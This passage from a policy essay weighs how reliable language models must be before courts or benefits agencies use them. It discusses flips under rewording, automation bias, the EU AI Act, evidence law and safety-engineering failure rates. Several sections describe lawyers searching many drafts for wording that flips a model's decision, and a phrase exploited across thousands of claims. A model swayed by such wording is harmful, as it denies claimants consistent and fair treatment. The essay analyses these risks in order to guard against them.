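When a system passes some cases to people, human errors also affect the results, so *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) argues for judging the output of the whole system. If the model decides the easier half of claims with a 3% error rate and caseworkers decide the harder half with a 15% error rate, the agency gets 9% of all claims wrong. The agency may also want caseworkers to check the model's answers, but this protects claimants only if the caseworkers notice the wrong ones.

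Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested this with 66 law students and real debt cases from Los Angeles. A court can grant a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond, but it must first check the creditor's paperwork. The students had up to ten minutes to check each case against seven legal requirements, compared with about four minutes per case for the court's attorneys. A random group of students also saw recommendations from an assistant built on GPT-4.1, with quotations from the file.

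Students with the assistant were right on about 94% of requirements, compared with 88% for those without it, and spent 26% less time on each. The assistant alone scored about 93%, so the students may have added little to its advice. Accuracy is also a weak measure here because most of the paperwork was in order, so someone who approved everything would also have scored about 94%.

The number of defects found is more informative. According to the published rates, the assisted students found about 75 of 89 defects, while the unassisted students found about 67. The assisted students also reported roughly half as many defects that didn't exist. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations about requirements that unassisted students had judged correctly.

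Court staff have more experience than these students but less time. A four-hour session also can't show whether reviewers would stay alert after months of mostly correct advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contradictory information. It notes that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers with no stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their normal work, which is mildly reassuring for a benefits agency.

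Seeing the model's answer first could still influence a caseworker. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, lists studies of confirmation bias and of anchoring, in which an initial figure pulls later judgments towards it. Worledge and colleagues showed the advice alongside each requirement, so their experiment doesn't show what the students would have done if they had decided first. An agency could test for this influence by having caseworkers record a decision on a random sample of claims before they see the model's answer. It could also plant some wrong answers and count how many the caseworkers catch. Deciding first gives up much of the time the model saves, which is a reason to do it only on a sample.

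Flips are hard for reviewers to catch. The students could check a payment date against a page in the file, but no page in the warehouse worker's file settles whether she had good cause. The expert in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study found nothing unsound in analyses that reached opposite results, so a caseworker who sees only one such analysis has no obvious reason to reject it. The agency would do better to show the caseworker how the runs split and, when the split is close, an analysis for each side.

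### Fixing the output

The agency could try to make the model give the same answer on every run instead of voting. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. In Yagubyan's study, it cut the share of runs that differed from the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the provider's servers, but some of it may come from shuffling the order of the two answers, if he did that in these runs too. With shuffling, a model that always picked the first answer would split its choices about evenly between the two, as GPT-4.1-mini did on one question.

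Software that always adds numbers in the same order can remove the remaining variation in a model's answers if the agency runs the model itself. An appeal tribunal could then reproduce the answer the claimant received. But a repeatable answer can still be arbitrary, and repeated runs of the worker's file would no longer show that the question was close. To find that out, the agency would have to test the model separately with random sampling switched on, or with reworded files.

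A deterministic model is still sensitive to wording, and that sensitivity is easier to exploit. With random sampling, a draft that gets "refuse" when a lawyer tests it might get "grant" when the agency runs it. But if she can test it on the same deterministic system with the same instructions, she knows the result before she files.

The agency could also limit the model to extracting facts from the file, such as the worker's hours before and after the cut and the date of any offer to restore them. Ordinary code would then apply the rule. Worledge and colleagues' assistant works partly this way. The model judges narrow sub-requirements, and a case fails a requirement if it fails any part of it. If the code were written correctly, the employer's offer could never turn a refusal into a grant.

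A change of wording would then matter only if it changed an extracted fact, and a caseworker can check those facts against the file. Someone still has to decide whether a cut from 38 hours to 20 gives a worker good cause to resign. If the agency writes the wrong answer into the code, every claimant in that position will get the wrong decision, as happened with MiDAS in Michigan.

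## What law and safety engineering already require

A court or benefits agency that wants to use a language model also has to follow existing rules. The EU's AI Act regulates systems that help decide court cases and benefit claims. American evidence law controls what evidence the parties may present in court, and in 2016 PCAST, the US president's science advisory council, proposed a stricter test for forensic methods. Professional bodies tell lawyers and judges how to behave when they use AI. Engineers have much older standards for equipment whose failure can kill people, which set maximum failure rates according to how much harm a failure could do.

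| Rules | What they concern | Maximum failure rate | Who must show it | Repetition, rewording or deliberate search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Accuracy, robustness and oversight of a system | None | The system's provider | Inconsistencies in general, and inputs designed to cause mistakes |
| US evidence law | Reliability of the method behind the evidence | None | The party offering the evidence | None by name |
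| PCAST report | Error rates of forensic methods | Below 5% for false matches | Researchers, through published tests | Repetition |
| Professional guidance | Conduct of lawyers and judges | None | The lawyer or judge | None |
| IEC 61508 | Dangerous failures of safety equipment | Four bands | The manufacturer | None by name |
| Aviation rules | Catastrophic failures of aircraft systems | One in a billion flight hours | The manufacturer | Repeatable behaviour of flight software |

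### Which tools the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those for uses listed in Annex III. Point 8(a) covers systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. Recital 61 gives possible bias, error and opacity as the reasons. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so the Act would apply to the warehouse worker's claim if her agency were in the EU.

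Under *Article 6*, a system on the list isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. To be exempt, it must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

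The European Commission published its interpretation in May 2026, in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Among the examples for courts in the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a tool that drafts judgments is high-risk, even for small claims. A tool that reads the facts of a case and picks out the relevant precedents is also high-risk, but a keyword search of the same precedents is not. A tool that sorts incoming claims by type is exempt unless it also recommends whether the court should admit them.

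Some exempt tools could still determine the outcome of a case. The Commission treats software that builds a chronology from the evidence as out of scope because it organises facts without evaluating them. In the warehouse worker's claim, the employer's offer to restore her hours matters only if it came before she resigned. If a chronology reversed those two events, she could lose the benefit. The Commission also exempts a case-law search engine that summarises its results, although the tests of commercial research tools showed that such summaries can misdescribe real cases.

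Classification also depends on what the provider says the system is for. General chatbots aren't sold as judges' assistants, but Judge Wingate's clerk used one to draft an order. Under Article 25 of the Act, whoever gives a general system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that the original developer must then give the new provider documentation, a description of known failure modes, and technical access for testing. The developer is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An agency that builds its claims process on such a model could therefore be legally responsible for the model's reliability without any right to examine it.

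### Accuracy and oversight without a number

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently on both throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the accuracy level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

This kind of consistency concerns the system's overall performance over time. A model that decides 90% of claims correctly every month would satisfy it, even if one claimant in ten would get the opposite answer on a second run. The provider also chooses the metrics, so it could declare only accuracy, or a flip rate per comparison instead of the higher rate per case.

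Article 15 comes closer to addressing flips when it requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. An odd phrase in a claimant's statement seems to fit that description, so a provider that never tested rewordings would have trouble defending itself. But "as resilient as possible" doesn't set a threshold for testers to decide when a system fails.

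The cybersecurity requirements address deliberate search. Providers must, where appropriate, guard against inputs designed to cause a mistake, but the general duty concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. The employer's lawyer is entitled to file an objection, and each of her ten drafts may be truthful. It is far from clear that testing them on the same commercial model before filing one makes her an unauthorised attacker, though doing so has the same effect on the worker's claim as an attack would.

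Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the system to be designed so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. A further passage, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, spot anomalies, and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on its output. Making overseers aware of these problems is easier than improving their decisions. A provider could arguably meet this duty with a clear warning and some training, since Article 14 doesn't require measuring how many wrong answers the overseers catch.

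Providers of court and benefits systems also check their own compliance. Of the uses listed in Annex III, only some biometric systems need an outside assessor.

### The delay to December 2027

These duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems but did not change the substance of Articles 14 and 15. The European Parliament and Council say they postponed the date because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that enforce the Act.

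Systems already in use have longer to comply. If an agency puts a model into service in November 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Replacing the underlying language model ought to count as a significant change, because test results for the old model are weak evidence of how the new one will perform. A vendor might describe the replacement as a routine update.

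The missing standards would define "appropriate" in terms a tester can check. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards for the AI Act on subjects including accuracy and robustness. In July 2026 the Omnibus still cited the delay in these standards as a reason for the postponement, and it called on the Commission to have standards or other guidance ready in time. Without a standard, each provider has to decide how to count a flip and how many flips are acceptable.

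### Error rates as a condition for evidence

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before admitting it. It suggested questions for judges to ask, such as whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and what its known or potential error rate is. The Court set no maximum error rate and described the inquiry as flexible.

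The party offering the testimony must show that it meets these requirements, and since 2023 the text of Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has set the standard of proof as "more likely than not." The judge must find it more likely than not that the method is reliable and that the expert applied it properly. This does not make a method acceptable just because it is right 51% of the time.

Rule 702 governs witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by submitting a program's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence submitted this way if they would have applied to the same evidence coming from a witness. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. The judiciary's rules committee published it for comment in August 2025, and the comment period closed in February 2026. On the usual timetable, a rule published then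 can take effect no earlier than 1 December 2027, so Rule 707 was not in force in late 2026. The committees that review such proposals can also amend or drop them.

Neither rule mentions repeating or rewording a question, but a judge can do either. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 trust dispute in New York, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a damages calculation. The judge put one question about the value of an investment to Copilot on three court computers. The answers were about $949,000, about $948,000 and a little over $951,000. He thought the differences were small, but wrote that any variation called into question Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence. With very little effort, he had shown that Copilot's answers were not repeatable, although three runs can expose only frequent instability and New York's courts use an older admissibility test than *Daubert*.

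PCAST asked for much stronger proof in its report on forensic methods that compare features, such as fingerprints or the marks a gun leaves on a bullet. It argued that an examiner's claim of a match is scientifically meaningless unless someone has measured how often such claims are wrong. A valid method has to be repeatable (the same examiner reaches the same result again), reproducible (different examiners agree) and accurate, each with a known probability. In the report's statistical appendix, PCAST adds that the false positive rate, the share of samples from different sources that examiners wrongly call a match, should certainly be below 5% and perhaps considerably lower. PCAST wanted the evidence to come from tests in which the examiners don't know the right answers and the people running the test have no stake in the result.

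PCAST also used the upper confidence bound, as the benefits agency does in its test of 3,000 claims. One fingerprint study found 6 false matches in 3,628 comparisons, and PCAST reported that the true rate could be as high as one in 306. Another found 42 in 995, for which the upper bound was one in 18. The second study's researchers suspected that most of its false matches were clerical errors, but PCAST refused to remove them after the fact. By the same reasoning, if an agency's software misreads an answer, the agency should count it as an error. PCAST found only one well-designed study of firearms analysis and said that one was not enough.

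The PCAST report had no legal force, and the Justice Department declined to adopt its recommendations on which evidence courts should admit. Its method would still suit a legal model. The agency would need at least two tests by people other than the vendor, on claims like its own, with upper bounds on the error rates. But these tests would not measure the effect of a lawyer searching for a favourable wording, because they were designed for forensic samples, which don't adapt to the examiner.

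All these rules govern evidence that a party offers, not a judge's own use of a model to research the law, draft an opinion or, as Judge Newsom did, ask what "landscaping" means. A party might therefore have to prove that a model is reliable even though the judge can consult the same model freely. Benefit hearings are usually even less restricted, because agencies generally don't have to follow the formal rules of evidence.

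### Guidance for lawyers and judges

Professional guidance covers some of what evidence law leaves out, mainly by saying who is responsible for errors. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says lawyers must understand the limits of the AI tools they use and check the output as carefully as the tool and task require. In its example, a lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

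The opinion describes a sampling test but doesn't specify a sample size. If the lawyer checks 30 contracts and finds no errors, the tool could still be wrong on up to 10% of the rest, at 95% confidence. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on what the contracts are for, and the opinion leaves the decision to her.

Guidance for judges in England and Wales, revised in October 2025, makes them personally responsible for whatever appears in their name and warns against relying on AI for information they can't verify. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, from July 2025, cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI. The Council of Europe's 2018 charter on AI in judicial systems calls for users to keep control of AI tools. The Council's 2024 AI convention commits governments to promote reliability "as appropriate". None of these documents sets a reliability level.

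Making judges responsible gives them a reason to check citations and quotations. It does much less to catch flips, because a judge can't find them by checking the statements in a single analysis.

### Failure rates in safety engineering

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety equipment, such as a system that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each level has one target failure range for equipment that has to act no more than once a year and another for equipment that acts more often or continuously.

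| Level | Chance of dangerous failure each time it has to act | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a failure probability below 10⁻⁵, which is stricter than the standard's range for rarely used equipment.

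Engineers choose the level by working backwards from how often the harm can be tolerated. Suppose the pressure in a tank would reach a dangerous level once every ten years, and society will accept an explosion once every 50,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which is in the SIL 3 range.

The table's hourly column applies to the agency's model, because the model decides 20,000 claims a year. A vendor might wrongly call the model SIL 3, because 3,000 pairs of claims without a flip give an upper bound of 0.1%, or 10⁻³. In the hourly column, even SIL 1, the lowest level, allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The model would decide about 228,000 claims in that time. If every flip counted as a dangerous failure, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 228 dangerous failures.

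Aviation sets a single target for the worst outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US regulator's figure of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which the regulator's guidance derives from past accidents. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours for all systems together. The regulators assumed that there are about a hundred ways a system failure could cause a catastrophe on an aircraft, and divided that rate equally among them to get one per billion hours for each.

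Testing alone can't confirm such a rate, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave, so both industries also rely on evidence about how the system was designed and built. Engineers calculate hardware failure rates from the known rates of the parts. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures come from design mistakes, so IEC 61508 prescribes development methods for each level, such as modular design, code analysis and, at the higher levels, mathematical proof. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, also sets levels of rigour, and states that meeting one doesn't imply any particular failure rate.

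For the most critical flight software, DO-178C requires tests showing that each condition in the code can change the result by itself. Suppose the benefits rule were ordinary code that granted a claim if the employer cut the hours by more than a quarter and made no offer to restore them. Three tests would be enough: one where both conditions hold, one where only the first fails, and one where only the second fails. Reviewers can also trace each line of the code back to the legal rule it implements.

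### What can transfer to a language model

That kind of evidence hardly exists for a language model. Its code consists mostly of routines that multiply and add numbers, and nearly the same lines run for every claim. Testing the model on one claim could run almost all of the code and reveal nothing about how the model treats the next one. The choice between "grant" and "refuse" depends on billions of learned numbers, and no reviewer can trace any one of them to the rule on good cause. Pan and colleagues draw the same contrast with older expert systems, which reasoned from explicit rules that people could inspect.

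They propose examining the reasoning a model writes out, and they count a correct answer with invalid reasoning as a failure. A court should probably do the same, since parties are entitled to sound reasons. But Pan and colleagues note that the written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the answer. It can show that a decision is defensible without showing why the model made it, so it can't replace code review.

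Other parts of the engineering approach don't depend on reading the code. Pan and colleagues say a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which it holds, and documented evidence. "Our model is 99.9% consistent" lacks the first two. The agency could instead name the model and prompt and say that, for claims in English about resignation, fewer than one in 1,000 changes outcome when a caseworker rewords it. The claimant's adviser could then check whether her case is covered.

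A standard can also set a separate limit on the severity of failures. Rabanser and colleagues exclude the severity of violations from their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. A wrongful refusal may leave the worker unable to pay her rent, while the agency can sometimes recover a wrongful payment. An average error rate for both would hide that difference, so the agency could set a stricter limit for wrongful refusals.

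Aviation rules also forbid any design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. An agency can follow this rule by requiring a second check before any refusal of a claim by the model takes effect. Another copy of the model shouldn't do this check, because it would tend to fail on the same claims. Pan and colleagues suggest defining a model's work as carefully as a junior employee's but giving it as little authority as an untrusted computer account. Separate software that the model can't override would enforce the limits. For example, ordinary code could send every proposed refusal to a caseworker, and engineers could test that code to the usual standards.

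Language models can meet part of the repeatability standard used in safety engineering. US regulators expect flight-critical software to behave deterministically. An agency that runs its own model can make it give the same answer every time it receives identical text, but can't ensure the same answer when the text is reworded.

Safety engineering's methods transfer worst to failures that someone deliberately searches for. A failure rate per hour or per claim assumes that nobody is trying to cause failures, but an employer's lawyer looks for them and can reuse the ones she finds. Rabanser and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks from their measures. Pan and colleagues include expected adversarial conditions in the description of where a reliability claim holds, so a vendor has to say whether its figure covers them. For the agency's model, that means stating how many drafts the tester tried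 on each claim, whether the tester could see the answers, and how often the outcome changed.

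## Which standard to require before deployment

Existing law leaves courts and benefits agencies largely free to decide how reliable a model has to be. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers disagree on the standard. Some would accept any model that does as well as the officials it replaces, while others would not let even a perfect model judge cases. Better tests could settle only part of this disagreement, because the rest is about what a government owes the people whose cases it decides.

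### No worse than the people now deciding

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Volokh (2019) argues that a machine doesn't have to be perfect, because the people it would replace aren't. He proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten average performers carry out the same ten tasks, and experts rate the results without knowing which ones came from the program. He would consider the program good enough to use if it does at least as well as the average performer. Kieffaber (2026) goes further in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, arguing that machines will replace judges and that anyone who wants judges to stick to the text of a law should welcome this.

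The best argument for this standard is the harm done by turning down a tool that makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers do. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of claims and a model would wrongly refuse 3%, an agency with 40,000 claims a year that waits for a perfect model will wrongly refuse 800 more claims a year than it would with the model.

Arbel and Hoffman also insist on comparing models with the alternative. They reanalysed the published figures from Choi's study of reworded contract disputes and calculated that GPT-4.1's verdict flipped on at most 3% of the 2,000 rewordings in two of the five disputes, on 2% to 9% in a third, and on roughly 30% to 50% in the other two. They argue that people vary more. However, their human figure is the distance between one person's answer and the average answer, on questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The typical person was 21 to 23 percentage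 points from the average, and the three models were 20 to 24 points from it. Neither number measures how often a person changes her answer when someone rewords the question.

Volokh would have the experts judge opinions by how persuasive they are. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, object that models can write persuasive legal prose without doing the reasoning that makes a ruling legitimate. They want proof that a method is repeatable and that it measures the right thing, since a repeatable method can still measure the wrong thing. They are more hopeful about other legal work, but conclude that models aren't yet fit for judges' chambers.

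Their objection seems right about the contest. Opposite rulings can both read well, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's expert found, so a panel might give high marks to whichever one the program produced. Ten tasks are also too few to reveal a rare failure, or one that a shared program repeats across thousands of claims. Matching the present officials is a sensible minimum, but an agency also needs other evidence.

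### A ceiling scaled to the harm

A comparison with current officials is a weak protection where those officials are bad at their jobs. An office that gets a fifth of its claims wrong could buy a model that does the same. A ceiling scaled to the harm, like those in safety engineering, avoids this. Pan and colleagues give a simple measure of the quantity to limit:

risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

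Publishing a maximum error rate lets vendors know in advance what would count as failing. The closest legal example is PCAST's 5% limit on false forensic matches.

The formula can produce the same number for very different harms. Suppose one model makes an error on 1% of claims, and each error delays a payment and costs the claimant $100. Another makes an error on only 0.01% of claims, but each error costs the claimant $10,000 and causes her to lose her home. The expected harm is $1 per claim in both cases. Pan and colleagues warn that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are catastrophic, which is a reason to set a separate limit for each kind of harm.

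Someone also has to set the ceiling, which means publicly accepting that the system will injure some people. This is uncomfortable, but an office without a ceiling also accepts injuries to an unknown number of people.

### No flips among named rewordings

Some changes to a file should never affect the decision, such as a different layout or a switch from "I resigned" to "the claimant resigned". An agency could list these changes and reject any model whose decision flips because of one of them, even if it takes a long search to find the flip. This standard is attractive because it doesn't require agreement on the right decision, and because it accounts for a lawyer who tests her drafts to find wording that changes the decision.

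Fluri and colleagues come close to this position. They describe the inconsistencies they found as a major barrier to trusting current models with critical decisions, and say a model that often contradicts itself through randomness alone shouldn't be trusted in any high-stakes setting.

Yet they also explain why nobody could show that a model fully meets the standard. Proving consistency is computationally very hard for most properties, and a search that finds no inconsistency may have been too short. A model that refuses every claim would also pass.

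A short list of changes makes the standard more practical. Suppose ordinary software can put each file into two layouts, two orders of the parties' statements and three standard templates, which makes 12 versions. The agency can run all 12 whenever it decides a claim, and give the claim to a caseworker if any answer differs. If the server always gives the same answer to the same text, every claim the model decides would have had the same outcome in all 12 versions. At 40,000 claims a year, this takes 480,000 runs. It doesn't protect against changes outside the list, such as free rewording, which has far too many versions to run.

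### Safeguards around an advisory tool

Many lawyers and judges care less about a model's failure rate than about who is responsible for the result. EDRM's *Using AI for Legal Tasks* (2026), a post on a legal technology site, quotes Judge Scott Schlegel's view that AI can assist but "responsibility does not attach to a workflow." Under this approach, the model advises, a person decides, and the legal system catches the model's errors the same way it catches a clerk's or an expert witness's.

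In Arbel and Hoffman's proposal for contract cases, one party offers a model's output as evidence and the other challenges it. The party offering the output must disclose the model, its version, the prompt, the settings and the tools the model could use, so that the other side can rerun the query or write a different one. The judge can ask for results under other prompts or appoint a neutral expert, but still decides the case and gives reasons. Arbel and Hoffman explicitly don't recommend letting models draft decisions.

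They also argue that we can measure a model's uncertainty and use it to decide when to rely on the model. Some of their results support this. In a second test, on 119 recent contracts, six models picked the hidden term 87% of the time. All six gave the same answer on 89 contracts, and that answer was right on 87 of them, or 98%.

Other results should make a court more careful. Arbel and Hoffman note that for one of Choi's disputes, one way of measuring confidence implies a flip rate of at least 28%, while another implies at most 3.5%. A judge relying on measured uncertainty would first have to know which measure to trust.

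These safeguards suit a dispute between two companies with lawyers much better than a benefits claim, because the warehouse worker is unlikely to run a competing query. The disclosure rules also appear to cover only the query a party relies on, so a lawyer could try fifty prompts and disclose the best one, unless the court treats that as manipulation.

*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) describes a plan in Nevada that shows how a model meant to advise can become the decision-maker. The state's unemployment agency intended to have a model read hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend a ruling on each appeal. The agency expected this to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign or revise each ruling, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy whenever a referee revised one. Referees would hardly have time to read a transcript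 in five minutes, and it would be less trouble for them to agree with the model than to disagree.

Experts warned that if a referee signs a ruling that contains an invented fact, the claimant may be unable to get it corrected on appeal, because a Nevada court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's. Pasquale also discusses auditing officials for thoughtfulness, but Adam Samaha, who came up with the idea, doubted it would work well because rubber-stamping is hard to define and harder to prove.

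### Keeping models out of adjudication

Pasquale concludes that in most cases a person has to do the thinking. He relies partly on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a minister who had to consider objections to a development on land that Aboriginal women held sacred. The minister read a summary, but the judges held that he had to "apply his own mind to the issues" and that a summary gave him only somebody else's view of what the women had said. By that test, an official who reads a model's summary of a claim hasn't considered the claim, even if she makes the decision herself.

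He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as issuing a fishing licence or ticketing a driver filmed running a red light, as long as people can appeal to a human within a reasonable time. This exception does not cover decisions about unemployment benefit, which are neither simple nor low-stakes.

Other writers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that a model could predict a good judge's ruling perfectly and still lack the kind of rationale that makes a ruling valid, because its prediction comes from correlations between patterns in texts. Grimmelman and colleagues take no position on whether judging needs moral faculties, but they cite Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's view that in some contexts those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. Unlike a model, a caseworker can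 lose her job and apply for benefits herself.

Volokh replies that we should look at the output, not the method. He expects people to get used to AI judges, and points out that American approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978. He also thinks many people already distrust a legal system that is slow and unaffordable. Someone who has waited six months for a hearing may value a quick decision more than a human decision-maker.

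This position combines two objections that are not equally strong, and the first concerns equal treatment. A claimant who lost because the word "quit" was on her form gets no comfort from hearing that this happens to only one person in 1,000. But a claimant who lost because her file went to a strict caseworker has the same complaint, and many more claimants may be in her position. If people are the less consistent decision-makers, equal treatment favors using the model.

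The objection about reasons doesn't depend on how well the model performs, so better test results can't answer it. Critics of the objection can say at most that officials often fail in their own duty to give reasons, for example when they paste a stock paragraph into a refusal. That seems a reason to make officials do better, at least where the state is taking something away. An agency can meet much of the objection by letting the model approve claims but requiring a person to consider and explain every refusal. This arrangement wouldn't satisfy everyone, because an employer who contests a claim is also owed reasons when the worker wins.

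### What one proven inconsistency rules out

One counter-example shows that we can't trust a model "for absolute correctness", as Fluri and colleagues write. A critic might hope to skip these arguments by going further: the model granted a claim, then refused it when someone changed "resigned" to "quit", so nobody should use it to decide anything. One example doesn't establish that broader conclusion.

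A critic who wants to ban language models from deciding cases because they make mistakes must also assume that only an infallible decision-maker may decide cases, a standard no judge would meet. Even fingerprint examiners, whose work leaves less room for opinion, changed about a tenth of their decisions when they saw the same prints months later.

One flip is also weak evidence about how many others there are. If it turned up in a random sample of 3,000 claims, the true rate could be as low as one in 58,000 or as high as one in 630, with 95% confidence at each end. If someone found it by searching for flips, we learn only that the rate isn't zero. The flip does undermine the decision in that claimant's case, and a person should decide her claim again whatever the overall rate is.

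The argument is stronger if the claim was easy. Suttle and Lillis expect competent decision-makers to answer a straightforward question correctly whatever the parties argue. If the model changes its answer on an easy claim, that suggests something irrelevant is influencing it and could be influencing its answers in other cases. A change on an appeal that split the judges may just reflect a close case.

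The case for requiring a stricter standard is much stronger if a party can find and exploit the inconsistency. Suppose a certain phrase turns every "grant" into "refuse", and claimants happen to use it in one file in 2,000. In an office that decides 40,000 claims a year, the phrase affects at most 20 people. Then a firm that contests 2,000 claims a year for employers discovers the phrase and puts it in every objection. The same fault in the same model can now affect 2,000 people a year.

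Volokh regards tricks that exploit an AI judge's weaknesses as a major concern, though he tentatively thinks they don't rule out AI judges. Lawyers exploit human judges' weaknesses too, for instance by hiring an advocate whom the judge likes, but such a trick affects only that judge's cases. One program may decide most of the cases in a jurisdiction, so a trick that works on it could affect all of them. We also don't expect a human judge to reverse herself because of a few magic words.

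Kieffaber also points out a difficulty with letting anyone run the judging program. An advocacy group could check it for racial bias, but a litigant could also run thousands of versions of her case to find one that wins. He imagines a state model called Judge.AI that decides cases and can give advisory opinions beforehand. Honest citizens could use these opinions to learn what the law requires, and a lawyer could use them to test drafts. An agency could instead give access to approved researchers and log what they try. The researchers would need extensive access, or lawyers may find the program's faults before they do.

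If a party can reproduce even one flip at will, an agency has good reason to stop using the model on contested claims until someone has repaired it and searched again for flips. The agency need only count a single flip that turns up in a random sample.

### Matching the evidence to the use

An office needs stronger proof of reliability before it lets a model refuse benefits than before it uses one to find cases. The table lists the proposed standard for each use.

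| Evidence | Legal research | Drafting | Triage | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error rate | Wrong or misdescribed sources | Errors left after human review | Claims in the wrong queue, by type | Separate upper bounds for wrongful refusals and wrongful grants |
| Repeat and reword tests | Compare the sources found | Check whether the outcome changes | Random sample from each queue | Thousands of random cases |
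| Deliberate search | Optional | If the parties' own text goes in | If the queue affects delay or outcome | Always, with the number of tries stated |
| Abstention | Can report that it found nothing | No proposed outcome when runs split | Unclear claims go to a person | Split cases go to a person, and the office reports how many |
| Appeal | Other side checks the sources | Ordinary appeal, with AI use disclosed | Quick request for another queue | New decision by someone who hasn't seen the model's answer |
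| Monitoring | Spot checks of citations | Share of drafts that reviewers change | People re-sort a random sample | People redo a random sample every month |
| Retest after a model change | Short fixed set of questions | Outcome tests | Full reword test | Full reword and search tests before use |

The right standard depends on how people use the tool's output, not on what the vendor calls it. Nevada's tool drafts rulings, but if referees have only five minutes to review each draft, the agency should test the tool as if it made the final decisions. Triage can also decide a claim in practice. A worker whose claim sits in the "doubtful" queue for six months may have found another job or lost her flat by the time anyone reads it.

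Arbel and Hoffman make similar distinctions for judges who use models on their own. Asking a model how people ordinarily use a word is like looking it up in a dictionary, and the judge should report the query. If she asks what a particular contract would have said, she is creating new evidence, so she should tell the parties beforehand which model and prompt she plans to use.

Volokh would let a model move from drafting to deciding once judges consistently adopt its drafts. But a judge who signs every draft without reviewing it also produces a perfect adoption rate, so the office should count only cases in which the judge decided before seeing the draft.

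Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. This is fair, but a model that abstains on every hard claim could have an excellent record. An office needs to see both the model's failure rate and the share of claims on which it abstained.

### A test plan for 40,000 cases a year

A benefits office that decides 40,000 claims a year might allow at most one decision in 1,000 to depend on how the facts are worded. At that limit, 40 people a year would have received a different decision if someone else had written up the same facts. If neither wording is more natural than the other, about 20 of them received the wrong decision.

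The office can support that ceiling at 95% confidence by testing about 3,000 random cases and finding no flips, or by testing about 6,300 and finding no more than two. It has to choose one of these tests before it starts. The larger test is less likely to reject a good model. If the true rate is one flip in 5,000 cases, the model passes the larger test 87% of the time and the smaller one 55% of the time.

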